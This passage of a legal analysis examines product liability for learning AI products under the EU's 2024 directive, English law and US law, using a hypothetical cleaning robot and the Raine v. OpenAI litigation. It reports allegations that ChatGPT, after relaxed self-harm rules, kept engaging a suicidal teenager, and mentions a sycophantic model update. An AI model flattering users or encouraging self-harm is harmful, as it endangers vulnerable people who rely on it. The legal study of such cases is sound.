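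Many business customers fine-tune AI models with the developer's approval. Such changes are within the developer's control, so Article 8(2) does not apply. For example, a company might turn a general chatbot into an adviser on medication using a fine-tuning service that the developer sells for this purpose. The company would be acting outside the developer's control if it instead downloaded the model's weights and removed the safeguards in breach of the licence.

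A licence that lets anyone modify downloaded weights falls between these cases. A court could treat the licence as the developer's consent to a customer's changes. But the developer may never have heard of the customer and cannot recall or correct the customer's version, so its control over the result is only nominal.

The customer may still be liable even if the developer consented. Article 4(10) also defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product or presents themselves as its manufacturer by putting their name on it. A company that sells the medication adviser under its own brand is therefore likely to be its manufacturer, with the original model as a component. An injured patient could then have a claim against both companies.

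How much fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification is also disputed. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that a customer should become a manufacturer under the directive exactly when it becomes a new provider under the AI Act. Providers develop AI systems or models, or have them developed, and bear most of the Act's duties. For general-purpose models, the Commission's AI Office proposed counting a customer as a provider if its modification used at least a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Very few customers would reach that threshold.

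Hacker and Holweg would keep the computing threshold but add a check for serious new risks, because even a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly. A customer that failed the check would become a provider, however little computing power it had used. This brings their test closer to the directive's, which concerns hazards and has no such threshold.

Even if the two laws matched exactly, there would still be problems. Hacker and Holweg describe a chatbot that gives factory workers dangerous maintenance instructions because the customer connected it to outdated documents. They would not normally treat this as a substantial modification of the model, and they expect tort law to deal with the injuries. But if the customer developed the chatbot as a whole, a court could hold the customer liable as its manufacturer without finding that the customer had substantially modified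 the model inside it.

Wagner's reading would apply to more customers. He would consider a modification substantial if it affects the safety features of at least part of a product. This would cover most harmful fine-tuning, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 4(18), which generally also requires an unforeseen change in performance, purpose or type.

A customer liable under Article 8(2) can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This defence suits a refurbished phone with a new screen and its old battery. Fine-tuning, however, may adjust every weight in a model, leaving no part unaffected. Some methods leave the original weights alone and train a small addition, but the addition can influence every answer.

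Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original would be more useful. Hacker and Holweg note that anyone who keeps a copy of the original can test whether a harmful answer comes from that model or from the customer's changes. If the original gives the same dangerous advice about a drug, the customer has good evidence that its fine-tuning was not to blame.

### Changes planned in advance

The AI Act also distinguishes planned changes from unplanned ones. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. Under Article 25, a customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies the system, puts its own name on it, or gives an ordinary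 system a high-risk purpose. Hacker and Holweg's example of the last case is a personnel department that uses ChatGPT to screen a few job applicants.

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the initial assessment and technical documentation.

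The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a similar procedure. Since December 2022, federal law has expressly allowed it to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a plan might let a company retrain a model on images from a new type of scanner, as long as the model still meets a stated level of accuracy. The company can then make changes that follow the plan without a new application for each one.

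These procedures require more than the directive's two-part test, under which the manufacturer need only have foreseen the change in its own risk assessment. In the EU, a manufacturer can still be liable if a planned update makes its product defective. FDA approval may offer more protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law bars many state-law claims over devices that have passed premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review.

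### The ten-year expiry period and how it restarts

Whether a manufacturer foresaw a change can also determine how long it stays liable. Article 17 keeps the 1985 Directive's ten-year limit, counted from when the product reached the market, and extends it to 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and Baker McKenzie (2025) lists software updates and continuous learning as possible causes. Under recital 58, smaller updates do not restart the period.

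Suppose the robot reached the market in March 2027, an update made it faster in June 2036, and it injured a child in May 2037. If the update was a substantial modification, the new expiry period runs until June 2046. The family would normally have to sue well before then, because Article 16 gives them three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who could be liable. If the manufacturer had foreseen the higher speed in its initial risk assessment, the update may not count as a substantial modification. In that case, the family's claim under the directive would have expired in March 2037, two months before the accident. The manufacturer would benefit from having predicted the change, whether or not it had made the change safe. A negligence claim under national law might survive, subject to its own time limits.

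Izquierdo Grau thinks a fixed time limit is a poor fit for products that keep changing, particularly because the AI Act requires providers to manage the risks of high-risk systems throughout their lives. The European Law Institute had proposed lifting the limit for damage caused by machine learning unless the manufacturer proved that the defect was already present when the product reached the market, but the EU did not adopt this. Izquierdo Grau also accepts that ten years may be long enough because technology quickly becomes obsolete, though this argument is more convincing for phones than for cars or industrial robots.

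It is also unclear whether one company's modification restarts the period for another. If a refurbisher replaces the robot's software in 2035, Article 17 starts a new period for "that product", apparently for claims against anyone. This would extend the original manufacturer's liability for an old motor because another company had changed the software. A court could reach a fairer result by restarting the period for the refurbisher alone, since Recital 39 treats the refurbisher as the manufacturer of the modified product.

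### Older products modified after the cut-off date

Products that reached the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 Directive, as Cleary Gottlieb's *EU product liability reform* notes. Product Law Perspective (2026), a legal blog, adds that a later substantial modification or update can bring such a product under the new directive. The new directive's text supports arguments both for and against this exception.

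The argument for applying the 2024 Directive to the modified robot begins with recital 39, which treats a substantially modified product as a new product once someone makes it available on the market or puts it into service again. If the modified robot is new, it first reaches the market after the cut-off date, so Article 2 brings it under the Directive. Article 17 fits this view because it gives a modified product its own expiry period.

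The argument against the exception depends on the exact wording. Article 2 covers products "placed on the market or put into service" after the cut-off date, and Article 4(8) defines placing on the market as making a product available for the *first* time. Recital 40 treats a modified product only as "made available on the market or put into service" when the change happens. Article 4(9) limits putting into service to products that nobody had placed on the market before their first use, so a product that was sold and later modified does not qualify. On this view, a robot sold in 2025 remains the same robot after a substantial modification and stays under the old law. The legislators could have mentioned substantial modification in Article 2, as they did in Article 17.

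Rödl & Partner's *The New Product Liability Directive and Innovations in AI* describes modified products as "newly placed on the market". Recital 40 does not use those words, so the description assumes the answer to the disputed question.

The exception is easiest to defend when a company buys old robots, substantially modifies them and sells them on. Article 8(2) treats that company as a manufacturer, and its customers receive a product that differs from the original. The exception is harder to defend when the original manufacturer sends a substantial update to a robot that stays in the family's house. A court could still rely on recital 40, which covers changes made by software and does not require a new sale. If the update is not substantial, the 1985 Directive continues to apply, including its broader version of the later-defect defence.

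### English and American rules on alteration

England's 1987 Act has no test of manufacturer's control and no express rule that a substantial modification restarts its ten-year limit. The Act implemented the 1985 Directive. Wagner explains that under the Directive, someone who reconditioned a product became liable only if the work was fundamental enough to create a new product. Customers who make smaller changes are more likely to face claims in negligence or contract.

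American courts have long dealt with cases in which customers altered products. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a young worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, because the factory had substantially altered the machine after it left the manufacturer's control and the alteration had caused the injury.

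The same court limited this protection in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), after a worker lost part of his arm in a meat grinder whose guard someone had removed. It held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the dangers of a foreseeable alteration. An AI developer in New York could therefore have a good defence to a design claim if a customer removes the product's safeguards, but might still be liable for failing to warn.

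American law also protects suppliers of sound components. Under section 5 of the Restatement (Third), a supplier is liable if its component is defective and causes the harm. It can also be liable for a sound component if it substantially participated in integrating that component into the design of another product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. A developer that only sells access to a sound general model would probably not be liable for a customer's dangerous medication adviser, but it might be if its engineers helped build the adviser.

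This test differs from the EU's because substantial participation requires more than consent. A developer that sells a self-service fine-tuning tool may consent to customers' changes by offering the tool, without participating in any customer's design. It could therefore be liable for those changes in the EU but not in the United States.

American time limits vary by state, and some states set no fixed limit from the date of sale. The closest parallel to Article 17 is a federal law on small aircraft, the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994. It bars most claims against manufacturers after 18 years, but a new part starts its own 18-year period for accidents it causes. In *Caldwell v. Enstrom Helicopter* (2000), a federal appeals court held that a helicopter's flight manual counted as a part, so a revised manual could start a new period for accidents caused by the revision. Under a similar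 rule, each update to the cleaning robot would start its own period, even if the manufacturer had foreseen the update, and the period for the motor would stay the same.

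## Whether the product was defective, and at what moment

Even if the manufacturer controlled every change to the cleaning robot, the family must show that the robot was defective, because an update can work exactly as it should and a child can still get hurt.

### The European test

Article 7 of the 2024 Directive still treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and now also if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. Under recital 30, these expectations are those of the public at large, so an unusually nervous owner gets no extra protection. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presents the product, how long it should last and how people can be expected to use it. Foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children. Under recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective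 product safe, so the robot's maker could not avoid a finding of defect just by warning owners in the manual to keep toddlers out of the room.

Article 7 also covers a product's ability to keep learning, so a court can consider both the robot's condition when it was sold and how it could change afterward.

The date for judging the robot has changed as well. Under the 1985 Directive, courts applied the expectations of the day the product went into circulation. Wagner describes this as one of the concessions industry won for accepting a law labelled as strict liability. Under the new directive, if the manufacturer keeps control after sale, courts apply the expectations of the day that control ends. A robot sold in 2027 and updated until 2031 would have to meet the expectations of 2031. If the accident happens in 2029, while updates continue, control has not ended and the article gives no date.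 The most natural reading is that the court should use the date of the accident, but no case law addresses this yet.

The date matters because expectations rise. By 2029 most new robots might recognise a crawling baby, and the family could argue that people expect the same of an older robot that still receives updates. Under Article 7(3), however, a product is not defective solely because a better one exists, and an update counts as a better product. The family therefore could not win just by pointing to an improved version that the company released a week after the accident, but they could combine it with other evidence, such as complaints from other owners or a recall. Under recital 34, a recall counts towards a finding of defect but does not create a presumption of one.

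### The later-defect defence

Even after the family has shown that the robot was defective, the manufacturer can raise the later-defect defence. In *Piper v JRI* (2006), an English case under the older law, an artificial hip broke inside a patient because of a flaw in its surface. The Court of Appeal accepted that the manufacturer's inspections would have caught the flaw had it existed before delivery, so the manufacturer was not liable. The robot's maker might similarly test an unused robot with its original software and show that it stops for a child every time.

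In many cases the 2024 Directive makes that test irrelevant, because Article 11(2) removes the defence when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control. If last month's update caused the fault, the manufacturer cannot rely on proof that the robot was safe in 2027, since that proof also indicates that the update introduced the defect.

It is unclear who must prove control at this stage. The family could argue that a company relying on a defence must prove everything the defence requires, including that control had ended. The company could reply that Article 11(2) is an exception to its defence, so the family must prove that the exception applies.

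The rule also affects importers, because Article 11(2) takes the defence away from any "economic operator", and that term includes them. The company that imported the robot into the EU could therefore be liable for a fault in an update that it never handled and could not check.

### Designs that allow hazardous learning

The family can also argue that the defect was there from the start. Under recital 32, people may legitimately expect a manufacturer to design software and algorithms that prevent hazardous behaviour. On this argument, the defect is the lack of any limit on what the robot could learn, and the dangerous habit is only its result. Such a limit might be a fixed rule that stops the motors whenever a sensor detects something at ankle height, or a test that each new behaviour must pass before the robot uses it. If the robot left the factory without such limits, the defect existed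 on the day of sale, and the later-defect defence fails without any need to discuss control.

The design argument becomes important once the manufacturer has stopped supplying updates. If the robot learns something dangerous a year later, a court might reject the family's argument that the learning software was still within the company's control, but the family could still make the design argument. That argument matters even more for products that reached the EU market before 9 December 2026, and for products in England, because neither the 1985 Directive nor the 1987 Act contains an equivalent of Article 11(2).

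The design argument may also let the family rely on another case in which a court found that the same model's learning system lacked basic limits. Robots in different homes learn different habits, so a fault in a neighbour's robot proves little about theirs, but every robot of that model has the same learning algorithm. Under recital 30, a court can find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The Court of Justice took this approach to pacemakers and implanted defibrillators in *Boston Scientific* (2015).

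Recital 32 then states that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. Taken literally, this would remove the need to prove a defect, but Article 10 requires the injured person to prove one, and a recital cannot override it. The recital's sentence also begins with "Consequently", which ties it to the expectation that a good design prevents hazards. Read more narrowly, then, it would still require the family to show that the design lacked a safeguard people were entitled to expect. Suppose the robot had learned a new route along the hallway and hit a child who ran out from behind a door. If no reasonable safeguard could have stopped the robot in time, the new route alone would not make it defective.

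### Missing updates and the end of support

Recital 51 states that the directive imposes no obligation to supply updates, but a manufacturer can still be liable for an injury that an update would have prevented. Article 11(2) only removes a defence. If hackers find a way to take over the robot's motors and someone gets hurt, the company cannot avoid liability by arguing that the robot was secure when it was sold. The injured person would still have to show that the robot had become less safe than people were entitled to expect.

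The recital mostly concerns cybersecurity, but Article 11(2) covers any update "necessary to maintain safety". The article could apply if the company learned that its robots were developing a dangerous behavior and did nothing. The manufacturer is not responsible for the lack of an update if it supplied one that the owner did not install.

After support ends, the company can use the later-defect defence again only if it has really lost the ability to supply updates, because a missing update is then outside its control. The court would also judge the robot by what people expected on the day support ended, so a robot that lost support in 2031 would not have to withstand an attack that nobody expected protection against until 2033.

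The family could respond by pointing to the robot's expected lifespan, which recital 30 lists as a relevant circumstance. Suppose such robots usually last ten years, and the manufacturer always planned to support them for only four. The family could argue that the design was defective from the start because the robot had no safe way to operate without updates, such as an offline mode. This argument is weaker if the manufacturer clearly announced when support would end, though an announcement alone would not make a dangerous robot safe.

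Other EU laws do require updates. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of connected products, will require manufacturers to deal with security weaknesses for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. Its main duties are due to apply from December 2027. A robot that lacked a security update required by the Act could be defective for that reason, since Article 7 refers to the safety that EU law requires. The Act would not cover a dangerous habit unrelated to security. UK law requires less. Since April 2024, manufacturers of connected consumer products have had to state how long they will provide security updates, but they may choose the period.

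### The American tests

American courts mainly use two tests for defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits, and usually compares the design with a safer alternative.

Suppose an extra sensor would add $15 to the cost of each robot and cut the chance of an injury costing $50,000 from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 over the robot's life. The expected loss per robot would fall from $50 to $25. Because that $25 saving exceeds the $15 cost, leaving the sensor out would be hard to justify unless adding it made the robot worse in some other way.

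In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the Supreme Court of California allowed claimants to use either the consumer expectations test or the risk-utility test. If they choose risk-utility and show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the court limited the consumer expectations test to cases where users' everyday experience lets them judge the minimum safety of a design. Most people can judge whether a cleaning robot should run into a toddler, but it is less clear that they have settled expectations about how a chatbot should behave over months of conversation.

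Both tests apply to the product as it was when sold, and American law has no general counterpart to Article 11(2). Someone hurt by a later change must therefore show that the original design allowed the change, that the manufacturer breached a duty after sale, or that the change was itself a new sale.

### American duties after sale

Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) makes a seller liable for failing to give a warning after sale if a reasonable person in its position would have given one. Four conditions have to be met:

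- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- It can identify the people who need the warning and can reasonably assume that they do not know about the risk.
- It can get the warning to them effectively, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The middle two conditions were often hard to meet for older products, because a company that sold a drill through a hardware shop did not know who owned it ten years later. A robot's manufacturer often has the owner's email address and can put a message in the app. A chatbot's provider can show a warning before the next conversation. Software companies will therefore find it harder to argue that a warning was impractical. Liability still depends on reasonableness, as in negligence, and not every state recognises this duty.

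Section 11 is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if it acts unreasonably after voluntarily undertaking a recall or after a government order under a statute or regulation specifically requires one. The American Law Institute was concerned about the cost of recalling products whenever a company found a way to improve them. That concern is less persuasive when the company can repair every robot overnight with a software update. Yet under the wording of section 11, a company that knows of a software fault and does nothing may be in a better position than one that carelessly attempts a fix. The company that does nothing might still be liable for failing to warn.

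States also differ on whether a manufacturer has a duty to recall or retrofit a dangerous product. California's standard jury instructions allow a negligence claim for failing to do so, but the Supreme Court of Michigan refused to recognise such a duty in *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc.* (1995), a case about an industrial press.

### Whether an update is a new sale

Treating each update as a new sale would avoid most of these limits. If the robot's maker distributed a faulty update in June 2029, the court would ask whether the software was defective then. The best argument for this is that the Restatement refers to sale "or distribution", so the update need not have been sold for a price. The best argument against it is that the customer bought one robot, and the company has only serviced it since. A company that services a product badly may be negligent, but it is not strictly liable for selling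 a defective one.

A court could reasonably treat the update as a new component, much as the court in *Caldwell* treated a helicopter's revised manual as a new part. It would judge the updated software by its release date and the rest of the robot by the original date of sale. American courts have not settled the question. The argument also doesn't help a family whose robot learned a dangerous habit by itself, because the company distributed nothing new.

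A chatbot that runs on its provider's servers fits the idea of a single sale even less well. Its user never receives a fixed copy, and each conversation uses whichever version the provider is running that day. It would make little sense to judge a conversation in April by the model that was running when the user opened an account the previous September.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

This question could arise in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine's son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, at age 16. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, he began using ChatGPT in September 2024 for help with schoolwork. The original *Complaint* included claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The parents rely on the consumer expectations test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

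The amended complaint concerns changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The family alleges that OpenAI once required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 it replaced this rule with guidance to keep the conversation going. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) reported a further allegation that OpenAI weakened its protections two months before Adam died. According to Futurism, OpenAI moved suicide and self-harm from the list of prohibited subjects to a category of "risky situations" that called for extra care in the February 2025 version. OpenAI denies liability. It argued in its answer to the lawsuit that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

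The May 2024 revision came before Adam started using ChatGPT, so the family can challenge it as part of the product's original design. The February 2025 revision came while he was using it. If the relevant date is when he first used the product, that revision is a change after sale. But if each version counts as a new product, the court can judge the version he was using in the weeks before his death.

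Rewriting the Model Spec does not alter a model's weights, so the family would also need evidence that OpenAI trained or instructed ChatGPT differently because of the rewrite, and that this affected what it told Adam. The sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 cannot be that evidence, because OpenAI released it about two weeks after he died.

In a related case with a clearer change of model, the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after it was upgraded to GPT-4o (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025). If he used ChatGPT before and after the upgrade, his conversations might show what difference it made.

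On 3 February 2026, a California judge combined these cases and ten others into one coordinated proceeding, over the Raines' opposition (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The order also paused disputes over whether the complaints were legally sufficient until a new judge took over. According to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law Project, which represents several of the families, the cases share the allegation that GPT-4o is a defective product. The families who asked for coordination argued that their cases involved the same product and "even version". That may prove too simple, because OpenAI updated GPT-4o repeatedly without changing its name. The proceeding was still pending in October 2026, when *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that four new lawsuits were likely to join it.

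### What to compare the product with

Neither the European test nor the American ones specify a single standard of comparison, and the choice of standard can decide the case. Suppose the updated robot hits a child 20 times for every million times one crosses its path. The previous version did so 10 times, rival robots average 40, and a careful adult with a vacuum cleaner would do so twice. The updated robot is then safer than the average rival but more dangerous than its previous version or a careful adult.

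Comparing a machine with a careful human is easy to understand and seems fair when the machine takes over a person's job, but machines make different mistakes. A robot never gets tired, yet it might fail to recognise a child in patterned pyjamas whom any adult would notice. If a court asked only whether a person would have avoided the accident, it could find a robot defective even though the robot injured far fewer children overall than people do. It could also excuse a robot for an accident that no person could have prevented but a cheap sensor would have. With a chatbot, the court would first have to decide which kind of human to compare it with, since people expect different things of a friend and a therapist.

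In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), the English High Court compared a type of metal hip implant with other hip implants already in use when it came onto the market. The patients who sued lost because they could not prove that theirs was materially worse. For AI products, this approach requires companies to measure accidents in the same way, and it is too lenient if the whole industry is careless. Using the best product on the market as the standard would be too strict, because every other product would then be defective, contrary to Article 7(3).

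The robot's earlier version avoids many of these problems, since it ran on the same machine in the same house. It also shows that the safer behaviour was technically possible, which helps an American claimant who has to identify a reasonable alternative design. The family in *Raine* could use OpenAI's alleged earlier rule on self-harm this way. OpenAI might reply that the earlier rule was not necessarily safer, because a chatbot that refuses to talk could leave a suicidal person more isolated.

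Under the 1985 Directive, a product was not defective merely because a better one appeared later, and Article 7(3) of the new EU directive extends this rule to better products already on the market. The manufacturer could therefore argue that version 12 of its software is not defective merely because version 11 was better. The family would need further evidence, such as proof that the company knew about the decline or gained little in exchange for it. An update that doubled collisions with children to clean rugs slightly faster would be difficult to defend, but one that caused a few more minor bumps while stopping the robot from falling downstairs onto people might well be an improvement.

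Comparing the product with an earlier version is most useful when the complaint is that an update made it worse. This comparison cannot help if the product was dangerous from the first day, so competing products are then a better guide. Comparing the robot with a human matters more if the manufacturer advertised it as being as careful as a person, because Article 7 requires courts to consider how a product was presented.

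## Whether the harm had to be foreseeable

The cleaning robot's maker might accept that its robot hurt the child but argue that nobody could have foreseen the injury. How much this argument helps depends on the legal claim, because foreseeability matters at several points in the law and concerns something different at each.

| Legal question | What has to be foreseeable |
|---|---|
| Did the company owe the child a duty of care in negligence? | That carelessness could hurt someone in the child's position |
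| Did the company take reasonable care? | A risk that a careful company would have guarded against |
| Was the design or warning defective under the Restatement (Third)? | The risk that a better design or a warning would have reduced |
| Was the injury too remote from the wrong? | The kind of harm that happened |
| Was the product defective under the 2024 Directive? | How people would use the product, and how other products would affect it |

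The duty of care is rarely in doubt when a product injures someone at home. English manufacturers have owed consumers a duty since *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), and a manufacturer can easily foresee that a cleaning robot might hurt a toddler. The duty is less certain if a chatbot encourages its user to attack a stranger. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway guards pushing a passenger onto a train dislodged his parcel of fireworks, which exploded and injured a woman further along the platform. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nothing about the parcel suggested a danger to her.

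In American product claims, the importance of foreseeability varies by state and by type of defect. California's Supreme Court let juries use hindsight to judge a design in *Barker*, but in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning* (1991) it required warnings only about risks that were known or knowable when the product was distributed. A manufacturing defect claim doesn't require foreseeability. The family might therefore claim a manufacturing defect, arguing that a robot that has learned to hit children departs from its intended design. The company would answer that it intended every robot to learn, so this one did not depart from the design.

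"Reasonably foreseeable use" in the 2024 Directive concerns what people do with a product. A court would consider whether the company should have expected a toddler to sit on the robot, or an owner to leave its sensors dirty. The phrase does not cover whether the company should have expected the robot's own behavior to change so that it stopped responding to toddlers.

### The responsibility gap

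In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the best-known argument that these rules do not cover learning machines. He starts from the principle that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. If an owner follows the manual and the machine goes wrong, the manufacturer is responsible, because it decided how the machine would work.

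Matthias argues that learning removes the manufacturer's control too. A programmer can find the faulty line in a conventional program, but what a neural network has learned is spread across its weights, where nobody can read it. A machine that learns by trial and error also has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, so its mistakes do not show that anyone programmed it badly. If it goes on learning after sale, its surroundings shape its behaviour as much as its programmers did. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold either the owner or the manufacturer responsible. He argues that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

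Curtis Karnow, an American lawyer who later became a judge, had already made a legal version of the argument in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996). He expected intelligent programs to interact across networks in ways that nobody could foresee, leaving courts unable to identify a single responsible cause. He proposed a registry that would certify programs, charge developers a premium based on risk, and compensate victims regardless of fault.

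Matthew Scherer, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), identified the rule that a defendant could use to make this argument in court. American law relieves a careless defendant of liability if a superseding cause, usually an unforeseeable later event, brought about the harm. Scherer warned that a court might treat an AI system's experiences after it left its designers as a superseding cause. The robot's maker would then argue that the robot's two years in an unusual house were such a cause.

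The responsibility gap has some force as an argument about blame, since an engineer who tested the robot carefully may have done nothing wrong, even if a child was hurt. Matthias also applies it to legal liability, where it is weaker because strict liability makes companies pay without blaming them. The argument is a more serious threat to a negligence claim, because the family has to show that the company failed to guard against a foreseeable risk.

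### The kind of harm and the way it happened

English courts do not require a defendant to have foreseen exactly how an accident would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in, a lamp fell down the hole, and the paraffin vapour exploded, severely burning one of the boys, who was eight.

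The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen an explosion. The House of Lords reversed them because anyone could foresee that a child might burn himself on a paraffin lamp, and it made no difference that the burns came from an explosion instead of spilled oil. Lord Reid called the lamp "a known source of danger" and said it was no defence that it had caused harm in an unforeseeable way.

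A defendant can still escape liability if the kind of harm was unforeseeable. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and burned the wharf down. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that the operators did not have to pay for the fire, even though they could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf.

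The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire sued separately and won in 1966. On the evidence in their case, a competent ship's engineer would have known that the oil could catch fire, though only in rare circumstances. The Privy Council held that even a small risk counts if it is real and a reasonable person would not ignore it. A reasonable person would not have ignored this risk, because spilling the oil had no benefit and stopping the spill would have cost nothing.

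These cases count strongly against the robot's maker. A cleaning robot moves around on a floor it shares with children, so a collision is a foreseeable kind of harm. The way the robot learned to cause one corresponds to the explosion in *Hughes*, so the broken wrist would not be too remote just because the company could not predict what the robot would learn.

The argument for a responsibility gap also tends to treat an unpredictable event as an unforeseeable one. A six is a foreseeable result of rolling a die, even though nobody can predict the next roll. Suppose a company has 100,000 robots in use, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance every year of learning to ignore something the size of a child. The company should expect about five dangerous robots a year, even if it doesn't know which homes they will be in. It can limit what all the robots learn, or set money aside for injuries.

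Users are less able than manufacturers to foresee harm. Andrew Selbst points out in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that people who rely on AI often cannot predict its individual errors. A doctor may know that a system misses one tumour in a hundred without knowing which scan to check again. The error rate is far more useful to the company that designs the system, so the responsibility gap argument is more convincing when applied to some deployers than to manufacturers.

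### How general the description may be

The answer from *Hughes* depends on how a court describes the harm. For the cleaning robot, it could choose among these descriptions:

- The robot injured someone.
- The robot failed to stop for a child in its path.
- After months of pushing past a soft toy in the hallway, the robot stopped treating small, slow objects as obstacles.

Whether an accident was foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. Almost any accident is foreseeable if the description is broad enough, so foreseeability would no longer limit liability. If the company had to foresee exactly how the accident would happen, hardly any accident would qualify, and a company could avoid liability by building a product too complicated to understand.

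English judges have not always described the harm at the same level of generality. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover slipped into a bath of very hot liquid in a factory. The danger of a splash was obvious, but nobody knew that the cover would react in the heat and make the liquid erupt a minute or two later. The Court of Appeal rejected a burned worker's claim. That decision is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*, since in both cases a hot liquid or fuel burned someone in an unexpected way.

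The House of Lords took a broader view in *Jolley v Sutton* (2000). A council had left a rotten boat on its land, and two teenagers jacked it up to repair it. The boat fell on one of them and paralysed him. The council argued that it could have foreseen only that children might fall through the rotten planks. The House of Lords held that it was enough to foresee that children would meddle with the boat and risk some physical injury.

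The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) takes a more principled approach in its volume on physical and emotional harm, limiting liability to harm that results from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. If someone hands a loaded gun to a child and she drops it on her foot, that person is not liable for her broken toe, because the gun would have been just as heavy unloaded.

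Suppose the robot's maker was careless in letting the software shorten the stopping distance without any minimum. That creates a risk that the robot will run into people, which is how the child was injured. If the same robot had instead learned to rest against a heater and started a fire, the fire would have been unrelated to the stopping distance.

This method works less well if the carelessness was releasing a system with no limits on what it could learn, because the relevant risk is then almost anything the system can do. The robot's body at least limits the possible harms, since a robot can hit people, trip them or catch fire but cannot recommend the wrong dose of a medicine. A general-purpose chatbot can discuss medicines, electrical wiring and suicide. Describing its risk as "harmful advice" is too broad to exclude much, while describing it as the exact wording of a dangerous answer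 is too narrow.

A workable way to describe chatbot harms would be by category, such as encouraging self-harm or giving dangerous medical instructions. If a company tests for a category before release, it can hardly argue later that it had not thought of that kind of harm. The absence of a test is weaker evidence that the harm was unforeseeable, since a careless company might have overlooked an obvious danger.

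Foreseeability also depends on what was known at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), disinfectant seeped into glass containers of anaesthetic through invisible cracks, and two patients were paralysed. Nobody knew in 1947, when it happened, that this was possible, so the hospital was not negligent. A company that keeps updating its product makes new decisions after each discovery. Microsoft might have had a reasonable argument in 2016 that it could not foresee everything users would teach Tay, but a company that released a similar chatbot a year later would not. Likewise, after OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update in April 2025, chatbot companies could hardly call sycophancy an unforeseeable result of training on users' ratings.

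### Unexpected behaviour under the 2024 Directive

The wording of the EU directive gives a manufacturer little room to argue that it could not foresee what its product would learn. Recital 32 and Article 7 cover the effects of other products only if they are "reasonably foreseeable", but place no such limit on the effects of learning. If a strange command from a smart speaker makes a robot move, a court has to consider whether the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen the speaker's effect, but the text does not require this when the robot's own learning algorithm produces the same movement.

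The recital also covers "unexpected" behaviour, so a manufacturer cannot disprove a defect just by showing that the behaviour surprised its engineers.

The better reading is that the test does not require the robot's learned behaviour to have been foreseeable, though no court has ruled on this. A manufacturer might argue that the public is not entitled to expect protection from dangers nobody could foresee. Accepting that argument would make strict liability much like negligence. It would also leave little purpose for the separate defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, since an undiscoverable danger would not count as a defect.

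Foreseeability could still matter when courts decide causation. The directive requires a causal link between defect and damage but doesn't define it, so national courts will apply their own rules on remote consequences. They are not allowed to apply those rules so strictly that the directive's rights become useless in practice. An injury from a collision with a cleaning robot should meet any reasonable version of those rules.

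### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

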